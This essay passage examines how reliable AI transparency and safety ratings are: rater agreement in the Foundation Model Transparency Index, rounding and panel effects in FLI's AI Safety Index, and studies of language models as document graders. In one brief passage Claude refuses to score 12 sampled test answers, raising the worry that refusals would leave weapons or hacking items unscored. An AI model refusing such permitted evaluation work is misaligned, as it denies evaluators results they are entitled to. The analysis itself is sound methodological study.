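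The example answers may have mattered more than the wording. Wan and colleagues write that companies' answers became more standardized once they had examples to follow, and that almost every answer from IBM copies the format of the example. Such answers are easy to score. Two raters will also seldom differ when a company acknowledges that it does not publicly disclose the information, as Amazon did for 33 items and Google did for 30. If the raters who scored Google had the average 10.6 disagreements, all on the other 70 items, they differed on 15% of the items that required judgment.

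The 2024 edition used the same items and scoring standard as 2023, so comparing the two years gives some evidence on whether company reports alone improve agreement. Agreement rose from 85.2% to 85.3%, and kappa from 0.67 to about 0.70. Direct answers from companies made little difference to how often raters agreed, although the team had expected them to reduce subjectivity. The 2024 reports came without example answers, so this comparison doesn't settle what the 2025 format achieved.

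The published data can show how much the pattern of scores would raise agreement, but they can't separate the effects of new wording, example answers and more experienced raters, because all of these changed together. Comparing agreement on the nine unchanged items would help only a little. These items supply 126 pairs of scores in 2024 and 117 in 2025. At the overall rates, raters would have disagreed on about 19 pairs in 2024 and 12 in 2025, a difference no larger than its standard error. Having two people score some of the 2025 reports against the old items would be a better test.

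### What the companies' replies changed

In 2025, scores rose by an average of 9.71 points (median 9) after companies replied with clarifications, corrections or updates to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 items.

The raters disagreed on an average of 10.6 items per company, but many of those disagreements would have canceled out in the totals. If neither rater was consistently more generous, their totals for a company would typically have differed by about the square root of 10.6, or three points. The replies moved totals about three times as far, and mostly upward. A three-point difference is enough to reverse the order of Google (41) and Amazon (39), but not to move IBM out of first place. Without the 19 points it gained after replying, AI21 Labs would have scored 47, one point above Anthropic's 46 instead of 20.

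The 9.71-point average probably covers only seven companies, presumably those that submitted their own reports. Scores are whole points, and 68 points divided among seven companies gives 9.71, while no whole number of points divided among 13 does. If the other six gained nothing, the mean for all 13 rose by 5.2 points. The replies would then account for about an eighth of the average company's final score, rather than nearly a quarter (9.71 out of 40.69), and the estimated kappa for 2025 would be 0.77, still inside the range in the table. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic and DeepSeek also replied.

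Comparing the 2023 and 2025 editions suggests that most of the later increase came from new or clearer disclosure rather than from correcting raters' mistakes. In 2023, when new disclosures didn't count, Bommasani and colleagues report that eight companies on average contested 8.75 scores each and gained only 1.25 points. Many of the challenges rested on a misunderstanding of the item or of the team's reasoning. In 2025, when new information did count, companies gained about half a point for every item they updated. The comparison is loose because the items and companies differ, and in both years the team that had given the scores also decided whether they were mistaken.

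Wan and colleagues also mention that a small number of scores changed in this phase because the team made its standard more consistent across companies. Percent agreement can't detect an inconsistent standard if both raters are lenient with the same companies.

### Why another team could reach a different total

A second team could score the same 13 companies, with its two raters also agreeing 89.4% of the time, and still reach totals far from the published ones, mainly because it might collect different evidence.

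The seven companies that submitted their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. Some of this gap may exist because companies that decline to take part are less open in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six items that depend on something inherently public, such as open model weights or terms of use, where a search should find whatever exists. Companies with their own reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these and the others scored 3.5, a proportionally much smaller gap. A good part of the overall gap therefore seems to reflect information that a search could not find. For 59% of the items on training data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that prepared their own reports earned a point. A second team working without help from companies or the reports the Index has since published would have to score many of those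 items zero.

The team's trial of an AI agent showed that a careful search of public material can also miss information. Where Alibaba's and DeepSeek's documents were in Chinese, one Chinese-speaking team member annotated the relevant items. If both raters relied on those notes, they would both have missed anything that colleague overlooked.

A company's score also depends on which model the team grades. The team graded Mistral 7B in 2024 and Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, and Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18. Mistral had released the weights of the first model but not the second. A team that graded one of Mistral's open models in 2025 would have given the company at least the point for open weights, and perhaps others.

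The raters belong to the team that wrote the items, and people who have debated a question's wording know things about its meaning that aren't in the scoring notes. In the 2024 paper, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that future editions might use outside scorers to increase reproducibility. Both raters in 2025 were still team members, so the 89.4% agreement rate probably overstates how well two outsiders would agree on the same documents.

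The Foundation Model Transparency Index team does not appear to have published scores by individual rater or agreement by item. The papers report agreement only for each edition as a whole. The team describes its public repository as containing all the data associated with the Index, and lists the item definitions, each developer's score on each item, the transparency reports and the charts. AI Snake Oil's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, a post by the team behind the first edition, adds that the repository includes a justification for each score. Neither description mentions individual raters' scores or agreement by item. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 138 disagreements in 2025 were concentrated in a few badly worded items, which the team could rewrite, or spread evenly across all 100. They also can't check whether one rater was consistently more generous than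 the other.

A second team could still score the reports collected on Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), provided its raters could not see the published scores and justifications. These raters would have later evidence than the original raters did, because the published reports include changes that companies made after seeing their first scores. The exercise would therefore test the final grades, which most readers use, rather than repeat the first round of scoring. The second team should compare its results with the item-by-item scores and not with the totals in the text of the 2025 paper, where Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's total as both 43 and 46 and Meta's as both 28 and 31, though only 46 and 31 fit the published mean.

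## Expert panels and letter grades in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index relies much more on expert judgment than the Transparency Index does. Its reviewers read evidence about a company's conduct in one area, such as governance, and give it a single letter grade. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that runs the Index, publishes the average grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how well the reviewers agreed. The averages still show how easily a company's overall grade could have been different, and the older editions contain some clues about disagreement among reviewers.

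### How the panel graded in July 2026

The institute's staff organized their evidence on the nine companies into grading sheets covering 37 items in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. For each item, the staff explained what it covers and why it matters, and listed what they found on each company. The evidence included model reports, research papers, news coverage and answers to a survey, which five of the nine companies returned.

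All seven reviewers received the same sheets, which include a grading scale for each domain. They graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company one letter per domain. For risk assessment in the July 2025 edition, an A meant very high confidence that the company would detect dangerous capabilities in time to prevent significant harm. A C meant moderate confidence "with concerning gaps", and an F meant that there was no credible basis for detecting them.

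Items have no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer who cares more about whistleblower protections than about a company's legal structure can base the governance grade on those protections. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. Existential safety, which has four items, therefore counts as much as information sharing, which has ten items.

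Since the reviewers share one evidence set, their disagreements come mostly from judgment rather than from one finding a document another missed. The published procedure has no step in which reviewers compare grades. This keeps them independent, but it also lets one reviewer's misreading enter the average uncorrected.

### Where the letter boundaries lie

The Future of Life Institute has used the American grade-point scale since the index's first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). A plus adds 0.3 points to a letter's value and a minus subtracts 0.3, so a C+ is worth 2.3 and a D- is worth 0.7. The institute rounds averages down to the nearest letter grade, so a company needs at least 2.30 for a C+ and 2.70 for a B-. All 24 overall scores from the last three editions fit this rule. So do the 90 domain scores printed in 2025, except for one that appears as a D in a summary table and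 correctly as a D- later in the same report.

Rounding down is a normal way to use minimum scores, but if the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would have received a higher grade in July 2026. Anthropic would have had a B-, and only Mistral would have failed. Two of the report's headline findings, that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed, therefore depend on the rounding rule.

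The rule penalizes weak companies most because the gap between D- and F is 0.7 points, while the other gaps between adjacent grades are 0.3 or 0.4. If four reviewers give a company a D- and a fifth gives it an F, the average is 0.56 and the published grade is an F.

### What one reviewer can change

If *n* reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by a full letter, the domain average rises by 1/*n* of a letter. The overall score is the average of six domains, so it rises by 1/(6*n*). With seven reviewers, that is 1/42, or about 0.024 of a letter.

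| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | July score and nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | 0.04 short of a B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | 0.02 short of a C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | 0.01 above the minimum for a C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | 0.02 above the minimum for a D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | 0.12 short of a D |
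| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | 0.13 short of a D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | 0.05 short of a D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | 0.23 short of a D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | | 0.37 short of a D- |

OpenAI's score of 2.28 would have risen to 2.304, a C+, if one reviewer had given it a B instead of a C in one domain. Lowering one reviewer's grade by a full letter in one domain would have dropped Google DeepMind to a C- and Meta to a D. A single grade out of as many as 42 could therefore have changed each company's overall letter. A one-letter change moves the overall score more when fewer reviewers grade the domain, by 0.033 points with five reviewers and 0.056 with three.

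OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped 0.03 points, which is almost no evidence of whether the company's conduct got worse. Google DeepMind's score dropped more than twice as much and Alibaba Cloud's nearly four times as much, but both kept their letter grades. The table in the Future of Life Institute's July report lists OpenAI's grade as a C with a downward arrow, but a later paragraph lists it as "C+, 2.28". The institute's website lists a C.

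The domain letters are more informative. Between the two editions, OpenAI fell in risk assessment (B to C+), governance (C+ to C) and information sharing (B to B-), and rose in current harms (C- to C) and existential safety (D to D+). The reviewers' opinion of the company had changed, but the changes nearly canceled out.

### When the panel changes too

A company's grade can also move because different people are grading it, or because they are grading different things.

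| Edition | Reviewers | Kept from the previous panel | Companies | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7 | – | 6 | 42 |
| July 2025 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 35 |
| July 2026 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 37 |

Only four people have served on all four of the Future of Life Institute's panels. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was on the first but left before the second for lack of time. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford, joined for the latest edition, and two members of the previous panel no longer appear.

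A small change in the grading panel could produce a drop like OpenAI's. If five people graded each domain and one were replaced by someone who graded 0.15 points lower on average, which is half the distance between a C and a C+, every company's overall score would fall by 0.03, the same amount as OpenAI's, even if no company changed its conduct.

A stricter panel can't explain the whole pattern, though, because it would lower all companies' scores by similar amounts, and Meta gained 0.22 while DeepSeek lost 0.55. The eight companies in both editions fell by 0.16 on average, so OpenAI did better than most. That decline could reflect harsher reviewers or a real retreat on safety, since the panel criticized four leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause development. It could also reflect the two items the institute added to current harms, on safety incidents and military use, which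 mostly give reviewers new reasons to lower a company's score. xAI also did not return the survey this time, so the panel had less information about the company.

The institute could separate some of these effects with data it already holds. Six reviewers served on both of the last two panels, so it could recalculate the changes using only their grades in the domains each of them graded both times. This would remove the effect of changes in panel membership, but not of individual reviewers becoming stricter.

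### What the decimals reveal

The three reports since 2025 and the web page for the 2024 edition don't give individual grades, a measure of spread or the number of reviewers in each domain. The July 2026 report gives only letter grades for each domain, but both 2025 editions printed domain averages to two decimal places, which narrow down how many people did the grading.

Each letter grade converts to a multiple of 0.1, so the average of two grades is always a multiple of 0.05. The average of three usually isn't, and can be a figure such as 0.67 or 0.77. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 report, all 28 averages for risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance are multiples of 0.05, and some could not have come from three or five reviewers. Four or six reviewers could have produced them, but only through an unlikely series of coincidences, so two people probably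 graded each of these domains. The existential safety averages are consistent with three graders. In information sharing, all seven averages match a letter grade exactly, so either one person graded the domain or several agreed on every company.

The panel had six members that year, so a reader of the scorecard would probably assume that most of them graded each domain. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers per domain, and that edition's averages are consistent with five or six reviewers in every domain, with one exception. In information sharing, seven companies' averages fit five reviewers but Meta's 0.85 fits four, so one reviewer may have skipped Meta. The July 2026 report doesn't mention a minimum number of reviewers.

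If two people did grade those four domains in July 2025, they gave different grades in at least 17 of the 28 cases, because 17 of the averages fall between two possible grades. They therefore agreed at most 11 times, or 39%. Small differences are to be expected with 13 possible grades, but some were larger. Google DeepMind's 1.8 in risk assessment is possible only if one reviewer gave it a C+ and the other a D+. OpenAI's 2.2 in the same domain and Anthropic's 2.8 in current harms also require a gap of at least a full letter.

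The change in the number of reviewers may explain one of the sharpest falls in the Index. Anthropic's governance score fell from 3.70 (A-) in July 2025 to 2.82 (B-) in December. Both July grades must have been an A-, because no other pair of grades averages 3.70. If five people graded the domain in December and the same two gave an A- again, the other three averaged 2.23, about a C. The institute had also moved the lobbying item, on which Anthropic had done well, out of this domain, so the new reviewers may not account for the whole fall.

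### Disagreement in the reviewers' comments

The institute prints extracts from the reviewers' written comments, usually without names. These extracts are weak evidence of how often reviewers disagree, because the institute's staff choose them and a remark by "one reviewer" doesn't show that the others disagreed. They are better evidence of what reviewers disagree about.

In July 2026, the institute reported that reviewers "diverged" on governance at companies that disclose little. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers there. A reviewer who gives credit for the absence of reports will grade the same evidence differently from one who treats it as missing information. All three companies got an F, so the more generous view can't have raised the final average much.

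Reviewers also disagree about whether some practices are good or bad. The existential safety domain counts releasing a model's weights as support for outside safety research. In December 2025, two reviewers questioned this because releasing the weights of a very capable model might do more harm than good. They could therefore lower a company's grade for evidence that the sheet presents in the company's favor.

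Reviewers can also disagree for a third reason, which is that they weight items differently. One reviewer in July 2025 put more weight on how companies treat risks and who is in charge, reasoning that if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". Another reviewer could reasonably put more weight on how well a company identifies its risks, since it can't manage a risk it hasn't noticed.

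The comments give reason to doubt that reviewers apply the scale literally. In July 2025, a reviewer who gave Anthropic the highest risk assessment grade of any company also wrote of having "very low confidence" that dangerous capabilities were being detected in time. On the grading sheet's scale, low confidence is a D, so very low confidence should earn no more than that. Anthropic's average was 2.5. If two people graded the domain and this reviewer's grade was in the D range, the other must have given an A- or better. Much more likely, this reviewer was describing the whole industry or gave Anthropic extra credit for being ahead of its competitors. The institute intends the scale to be absolute, and grading by comparison would undermine that.

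### How reliable are the averages?

If a single reviewer's reliability in a domain is 0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.67 for the average of two reviewers and 0.83 for the average of five. The 0.5 is an assumption, because the institute doesn't publish the data needed to calculate the actual figure. Two scorecards that look the same can therefore differ considerably in reliability if different numbers of reviewers graded them.

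The July 2025 averages limit how high the true intraclass correlation could be. If two people graded risk assessment, as assumed earlier, and their grades were as close together as the averages allow, the correlation for a single reviewer would be 0.84, counting differences in reviewers' severity as disagreement. Much of that comes from easy cases such as xAI and DeepSeek, which got an F from everyone. Among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone, even this best case gives a correlation below zero, because the two reviewers differed from each other more than the three companies did. This result is rough because it rests on only three companies, and one consistently stricter reviewer could be responsible. Still, the grades in that domain separated leaders from laggards much better than they separated the leaders from one another.

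Estimating the error in points is more useful for the overall score. Suppose five people grade each domain, and each grade typically differs by half a point from the average a very large panel would give. The smallest gaps between graders that fit the July 2025 averages imply a typical error of about a third of a point, so half a point is not a pessimistic guess. If the errors in all 30 grades are independent, the standard error of the overall score is 0.5/√30, or 0.09, and a 95% interval extends 0.18 points either way. OpenAI's interval would run from 2.10 to 2.46 and include a C and a C+. Anthropic's would run from 2.48 to 2.84 and include a C+ and a B-.

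On the same assumptions, the difference between two companies' scores has a margin of error of about 0.25 points. The leads of Anthropic over OpenAI (0.38), OpenAI over Google DeepMind (0.27), Google DeepMind over Meta (0.69) and Meta over Z.ai (0.44) are all larger. Below Meta, no company is clearly ahead of the next one down, and Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. The order of the top four is therefore better supported than most of the letter grades.

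The independence assumption is weak because a reviewer who is strict about governance is probably strict about safety frameworks too, and then the errors don't cancel across domains. If the same five people graded everything with constant severity, the standard error would be 0.5/√5, or 0.22. This error would hardly affect the ranking, because a strict reviewer lowers every company's score, but it would affect the letter grades and any comparison between editions with different panels.

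### The case for discretion and confidentiality

Fixed weights would make the grades easier to reproduce, but someone would still have to use judgment to choose them, and the same weights would apply to every company whether or not they made sense there. The July 2026 panel found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but undermined by Meta's enforcement of an agreement that bars criticism of the company. A fixed formula would add points for the policy and subtract some for the enforcement, whereas an expert can decide that the enforcement makes the policy worth very little.

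Because experts weigh items as they see fit, two reviewers can accept every fact on the sheet and still give different letters, and a reader can't trace the difference. The institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between this discretion and keeping grades consistent across people and domains, and says reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. It also warns that it can't verify what companies report, and that limited public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. In the July 2025 edition, it advised readers to treat the results as "one input among many".

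The institute doesn't explain in its methodology why it keeps individual grades confidential, but reviewers may be franker if a company can't find out who gave it an F. Many of them are academics in a field where the graded companies fund research, provide access to models and hire students. Confidentiality matters less for reviewers such as David Krueger and Stuart Russell, who both criticize the industry by name on the Future of Life Institute's own website.

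The institute could publish some information about agreement without breaking that confidentiality. The number of reviewers per domain and a single Krippendorff's alpha calculated across the nine companies would not expose anyone's grade. The institute could probably also publish the range of grades for each company in a domain with five or more reviewers. With only two reviewers, the range and the average together would reveal both grades, though not who gave which. A larger panel would be the better protection in that case.

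### A more detailed rubric and Delphi rounds

Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a more structured way to give letter grades in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Their rubric has seven criteria, with 21 indicators that make them more concrete. Graders give each criterion a letter from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The rubric covers only safety frameworks, one of the Index's six domains. The Index's reviewers give that domain one letter based on four broad items, while a grader using the rubric would give seven letters.

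If two reviewers give a framework a B and a D in the Index, a reader can't tell whether they differ about its risk thresholds, its provisions for outside oversight or the relative importance of the two. Seven separate grades, one for each criterion, would show which criteria the reviewers disagree on, or whether they differ only in how they weight them. Separate grades would not guarantee closer agreement, though, because reviewers can interpret words such as "gold standard" differently.

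The proposal suggests applying the rubric through surveys, Delphi studies or audits. A survey could collect grades from many more experts than a panel of seven, which would reduce the effect of any one grader's severity. An audit could check whether a company follows its framework by using internal documents that outside graders never see, but the result might rest on a single team's judgment.

In a Delphi study, experts first grade separately and give their reasons. An organizer then shows everyone an anonymous summary of these, and the experts can revise their grades. They may repeat this over several rounds, usually until the grades stop changing much. The method suits some of the disagreements in the Index well. A reviewer who overlooked a fact on page 60 of the evidence would hear about it from someone else, and a reviewer who treated a clean record as missing information would have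 to consider the opposite view. Differences that remain after this exchange are more likely to reflect different standards.

The Index's reviewers had ten days to grade in December 2025, and adding a second Delphi round would mean either a longer process or older evidence at publication. Some experts may also move toward the majority to avoid standing out, or defer to a well-argued but wrong comment. Organizers who want to measure agreement should therefore use the first-round grades. Publishing the spread of grades before and after discussion would also show how much of the disagreement could be resolved by sharing facts and arguments.

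## Language models as graders of documentation

Double scoring 13 companies on 100 items takes 2,600 judgments, which is a lot of work for a small team. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude, can do the same reading quickly and cheaply. They can search for evidence or decide what score it earns, but a model's skill at searching is only a weak sign that it can score well.

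### Searching for evidence

The best test of how well language models search for documentation is still the Transparency Index team's 2025 trial on six companies. Annotators compared, item by item, what team members found with what an agent (a program that finds and reads documents by itself) found. On average, the agent found more than the team members on 13 items per company and less on 8. Wan and colleagues report that, depending on the company, the agent found more on 8 to 17 items and missed information on 4 to 16. It did better than the team for five companies and tied for Alibaba, at 16 items each.

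The results differed sharply by topic. On training data, computing power and other inputs, the agent missed information on up to 8 items per company and found more than the people on at most one. On usage, policies and monitoring after release, it found more than the people on 3 to 14 items. Wan and colleagues suggest that finding information about inputs usually requires a close reading of a few documents, while information about use is scattered across many. If they are right, an agent is better at finding a company's policies on its website than at reading one long model report, and grading safety documentation mostly requires reading such reports.

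The agent also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't. Spotting these often took deep knowledge of the subject, so team members reviewed everything the agent retrieved. Without that review, a search that finds more passages could also lead to more undeserved points.

The trial stopped short of scoring, so the Index's 89.4% agreement rate describes people only.

### A pipeline without human scores

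*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) automates both tasks. For each AI model, its pipeline works through a list of topics, such as jailbreaks and child safety. It writes search queries for each topic and collects passages from model reports, papers, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then read the passages independently and label the topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The majority label determines the topic's score, and the total is a weighted sum, with 25% of the weight on safety evaluation and 20% on critical risks such as biological weapons and hacking. Scoring 50 AI models cost less than $3 in total.

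Mamirov and colleagues do not compare the labels with human scores or report how often the three raters agreed. They say they "validated" the pipeline on many kinds of AI model, but this shows only that it can process varied documents. An "absent" label may mean the developer disclosed nothing or the search missed the right page. Nobody can therefore say how accurate the totals are, including the score of about 80% that puts xAI among the leaders.

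The exercise would also be difficult to repeat. The description of the pipeline doesn't name the three raters or explain what happens when they choose three different labels. It gives the number of topics as 23, but the accompanying list of weights has 36.

### When models agree on the wrong answer

A majority vote corrects errors only if the raters make different ones. Suppose three models each give the wrong answer on 10% of yes-or-no items. If their errors are independent, all three models agree on 73% of items and the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every item, but the majority is wrong on 10%, more than three times as many. Even if the models share only half of their errors, the majority is wrong on 5.8%.

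Language models are likely to share errors because developers train them on much of the same text. The Atlas's three raters also read the same search results, so one missing document could cause the same error in all three sets of grades.

Disagreement among models is also systematic. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of models that grade chatbots for psychological safety, found that leading models differed most on the safety-critical measures, largely because one model was far too lenient. That model gave an exemplary grade to a response in a case where someone had the means of self-harm at hand. Averaging several models' scores would keep some of that leniency. A majority vote among three models would overrule one lenient model, but not two.

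### AIReg-Bench

The most detailed comparison of models with people is *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). It tests how well models judge whether an AI system complies with the EU AI Act from its technical documentation. Companies seldom publish such documents, so the team had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. These cover eight uses, including credit scoring and exam proctoring, and five articles of the Act. The team steered a third of the excerpts toward compliance and the rest toward a violation.

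Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers attended a training session. Three of them then scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, just under the lower cut-off of 0.667.

Much of the disagreement came from some raters grading more harshly than others. On a five-point scale, one expert's scores ran 0.92 points low on average and another's ran 0.60 points high. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them, which seems right, because dropping raters after seeing that they disagree makes any panel look more reliable.

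The experts disagreed most about a credit-scoring system's risk management, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answered 1 would count as four points off even though one expert gave the same score. The experts could mark a case as difficult, but they seldom did, so these marks were of little use for finding the cases they disagreed about.

Ten models then scored the same excerpts with nearly the same instructions. The results for five of them show the main patterns:

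| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average difference from the experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.192 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest weighted kappa of the ten models and scored within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The model with the lowest kappa, o3 mini, scored above the median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on 1.7%. But it ranked the excerpts in nearly the same order as o3 did, so its main fault was leniency. Its scores would have been good enough for ranking, but a regulator using them to pass or fail systems would have approved too many. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

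### Why a median is easier to match than a person

The model's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 measure agreement with different things, so they don't show that the model agrees with the experts better than the experts agree with one another. The 0.863 compares the model with the median of three experts, which cancels much of the individual error that remains in full when experts are compared with one another. The two figures also come from different formulas, but this is a smaller problem.

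A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If we take 0.651 as the reliability of one expert, treating the median as an average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the three experts' average score a reliability of 0.848. When two sets of scores have unrelated errors, their expected correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. An equally reliable fourth expert would therefore correlate with the panel's average at √(0.651 × 0.848), or 0.74. A rater who made no errors would reach only 0.92.

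On these assumptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's advantage over another expert was about 0.12, rather than the apparent 0.21. A fair test would leave out one expert at a time, combine the other two experts' scores, and check whether the model or the omitted expert came closer to the combined score. Marino and colleagues have published the experts' scores, so anyone could run this test.

Even success on that test would apply only partly to safety documentation. Each excerpt addressed one article of the Act, so the models didn't have to find the relevant passage or connect it with another a hundred pages away. The excerpts also deliberately mixed compliant and non-compliant systems, which made high agreement easier to reach, and reports from leading developers probably differ less from one another than these excerpts did. AIReg-Bench is therefore good evidence that a model can score one adequacy item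 on one relevant passage, but weaker evidence that it can grade a whole report.

### Real policy documents and model cards

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) reports worse results with real documents. The team, at the Japan AI Safety Institute, had five models compare government and research documents under 15 headings, such as data quality and international cooperation. The models rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5. Three AI safety researchers also rated two of the pairs, and the models' ratings differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average.

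The three researchers' ratings, which the paper prints in full, differed from one another by about 0.8 points on average, so the models were further from the researchers than the researchers were from each other. Both comparisons are between individual raters, so neither benefits from the use of a median.

Semitsu and colleagues also found that switching models changed the average gap by 0.43 to 0.70 points, while switching the human rater changed it by about 0.3. They suspect the models varied more because the prompt had no detailed rubric or worked examples. But the human raters used a similar six-level scale with equally brief descriptions and agreed more closely. The study has clear limits because it used open-weight models that were not the strongest available, and because it had them rate how similar two policies were rather than how good each one was.

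Two other studies cover model cards, which describe an AI model's data, uses and limits, and data cards, which do the same for a dataset. In *MetaGAI* (2026), two students rated 100 cards for quality on a five-point scale, and their ratings correlated at only 0.44. With agreement that weak, the expected correlation between either student and even an error-free rater is only about 0.66. In *AdaQE-CG* (2026), six master's students rated 100 such cards. Correlations ranged from 0.204 to 0.509 for the students and from 0.118 to 0.331 for model raters. The models did worse, but the human results suggest that broad questions about a document's quality are hard for anyone to score consistently.

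No study published by late 2026 appears to compare language models' scores with human scores for leading developers' model reports or safety frameworks. The closest in subject is *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which gathers evidence on risks covered by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In that study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored AI models' answers to test questions rather than documents, and agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

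Claude also refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. If a model refused to read passages about weapons or hacking in a model report, some of the most important items would have no scores.

### Spotting what a document leaves out

Readers of a model report often want to know what the developer left out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in medicine, where AI tools write notes from doctors' conversations with patients. The team built 500 pairs of notes, each with one accurate note and one that had a single fact removed, added or changed. Models read the transcript and scored each note. A model would get 1 if it always scored the flawed note lower, and 0.5 if it guessed.

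Across eight task setups, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or changed facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting missing ones. When the team repeated the test, the models gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. A repeatability check would have made these graders look dependable, although they could barely detect missing facts. Asking the model eight times instead of once helped only slightly, and two of the setups showed the same weakness when the team switched from a GPT model to a Gemini model.

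Fox and colleagues think the model is worse at catching omissions because a missing fact leaves no text for it to point to. People may not share this weakness. In an earlier study the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

The models did much better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A multi-step version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the accurate ones. A single prompt with the same instructions flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, while the best scoring setup without a list flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. The single prompt caught the most flawed notes but still missed nearly two-thirds of them.

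Presence items already work this way, because the question tells the rater what to look for. An adequacy item that asks whether a developer tested for all the important risks is closer to the task the models failed at. A grader could break it into a list, but there is no transcript to base the list on, since outsiders don't know which tests a developer ran. The list would have to come from other documents, such as the commitments in the developer's safety framework or the tests in its previous model report. Human and model graders would still miss any test that the developer ran but never mentioned.

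### Judging whether safety research is any good

Some adequacy items, such as whether a test for dangerous capabilities is convincing, require careful reading and a researcher's sense of what could go wrong with the test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. The models they tested agreed with 41% to 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best at 60%, but the margin of error is about ten points, so even its result is hard to distinguish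 from guessing.

The 77% also overstates how often people agree, because the team selected pairs on which agreement was likely. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. In Baig and colleagues' analysis of the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which rereading can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work, and 21% from different views on what makes a proposal valuable. Experts who grade a developer's safety tests could easily differ in the same ways.

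Some of the models' errors had nothing to do with research judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite the rubric's instruction not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. Its overall score implies it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, which is worse than guessing.

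The same tendency could affect documentation grades. A model that scores a disclosure might give higher scores to text that closely follows the item's wording, regardless of substance. A company that copied the format of an index's example answers would then have an advantage. Marino and colleagues raise the related worry that developers might write their documentation to satisfy a model that checks it.

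### Changes of model and wording

An automated grader can change overnight when a team switches to a newer model, just as a human panel changes when its members do. In AIReg-Bench, GPT-4o graded on average 0.458 points above the experts' median, and GPT-5 graded 0.067 points below it. A team that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 would have recorded an average fall of about half a point on a five-point scale, even though no document had changed.

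Newer models aren't always better at this work. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests in August 2026, but Baig and colleagues found them close to chance at judging proposals. Settings also affect the results. Fable 5's agreement with the researchers rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum. Anyone who publishes a model's grades should therefore state the version and settings, and rescore some old documents with a new model before comparing grades across years.

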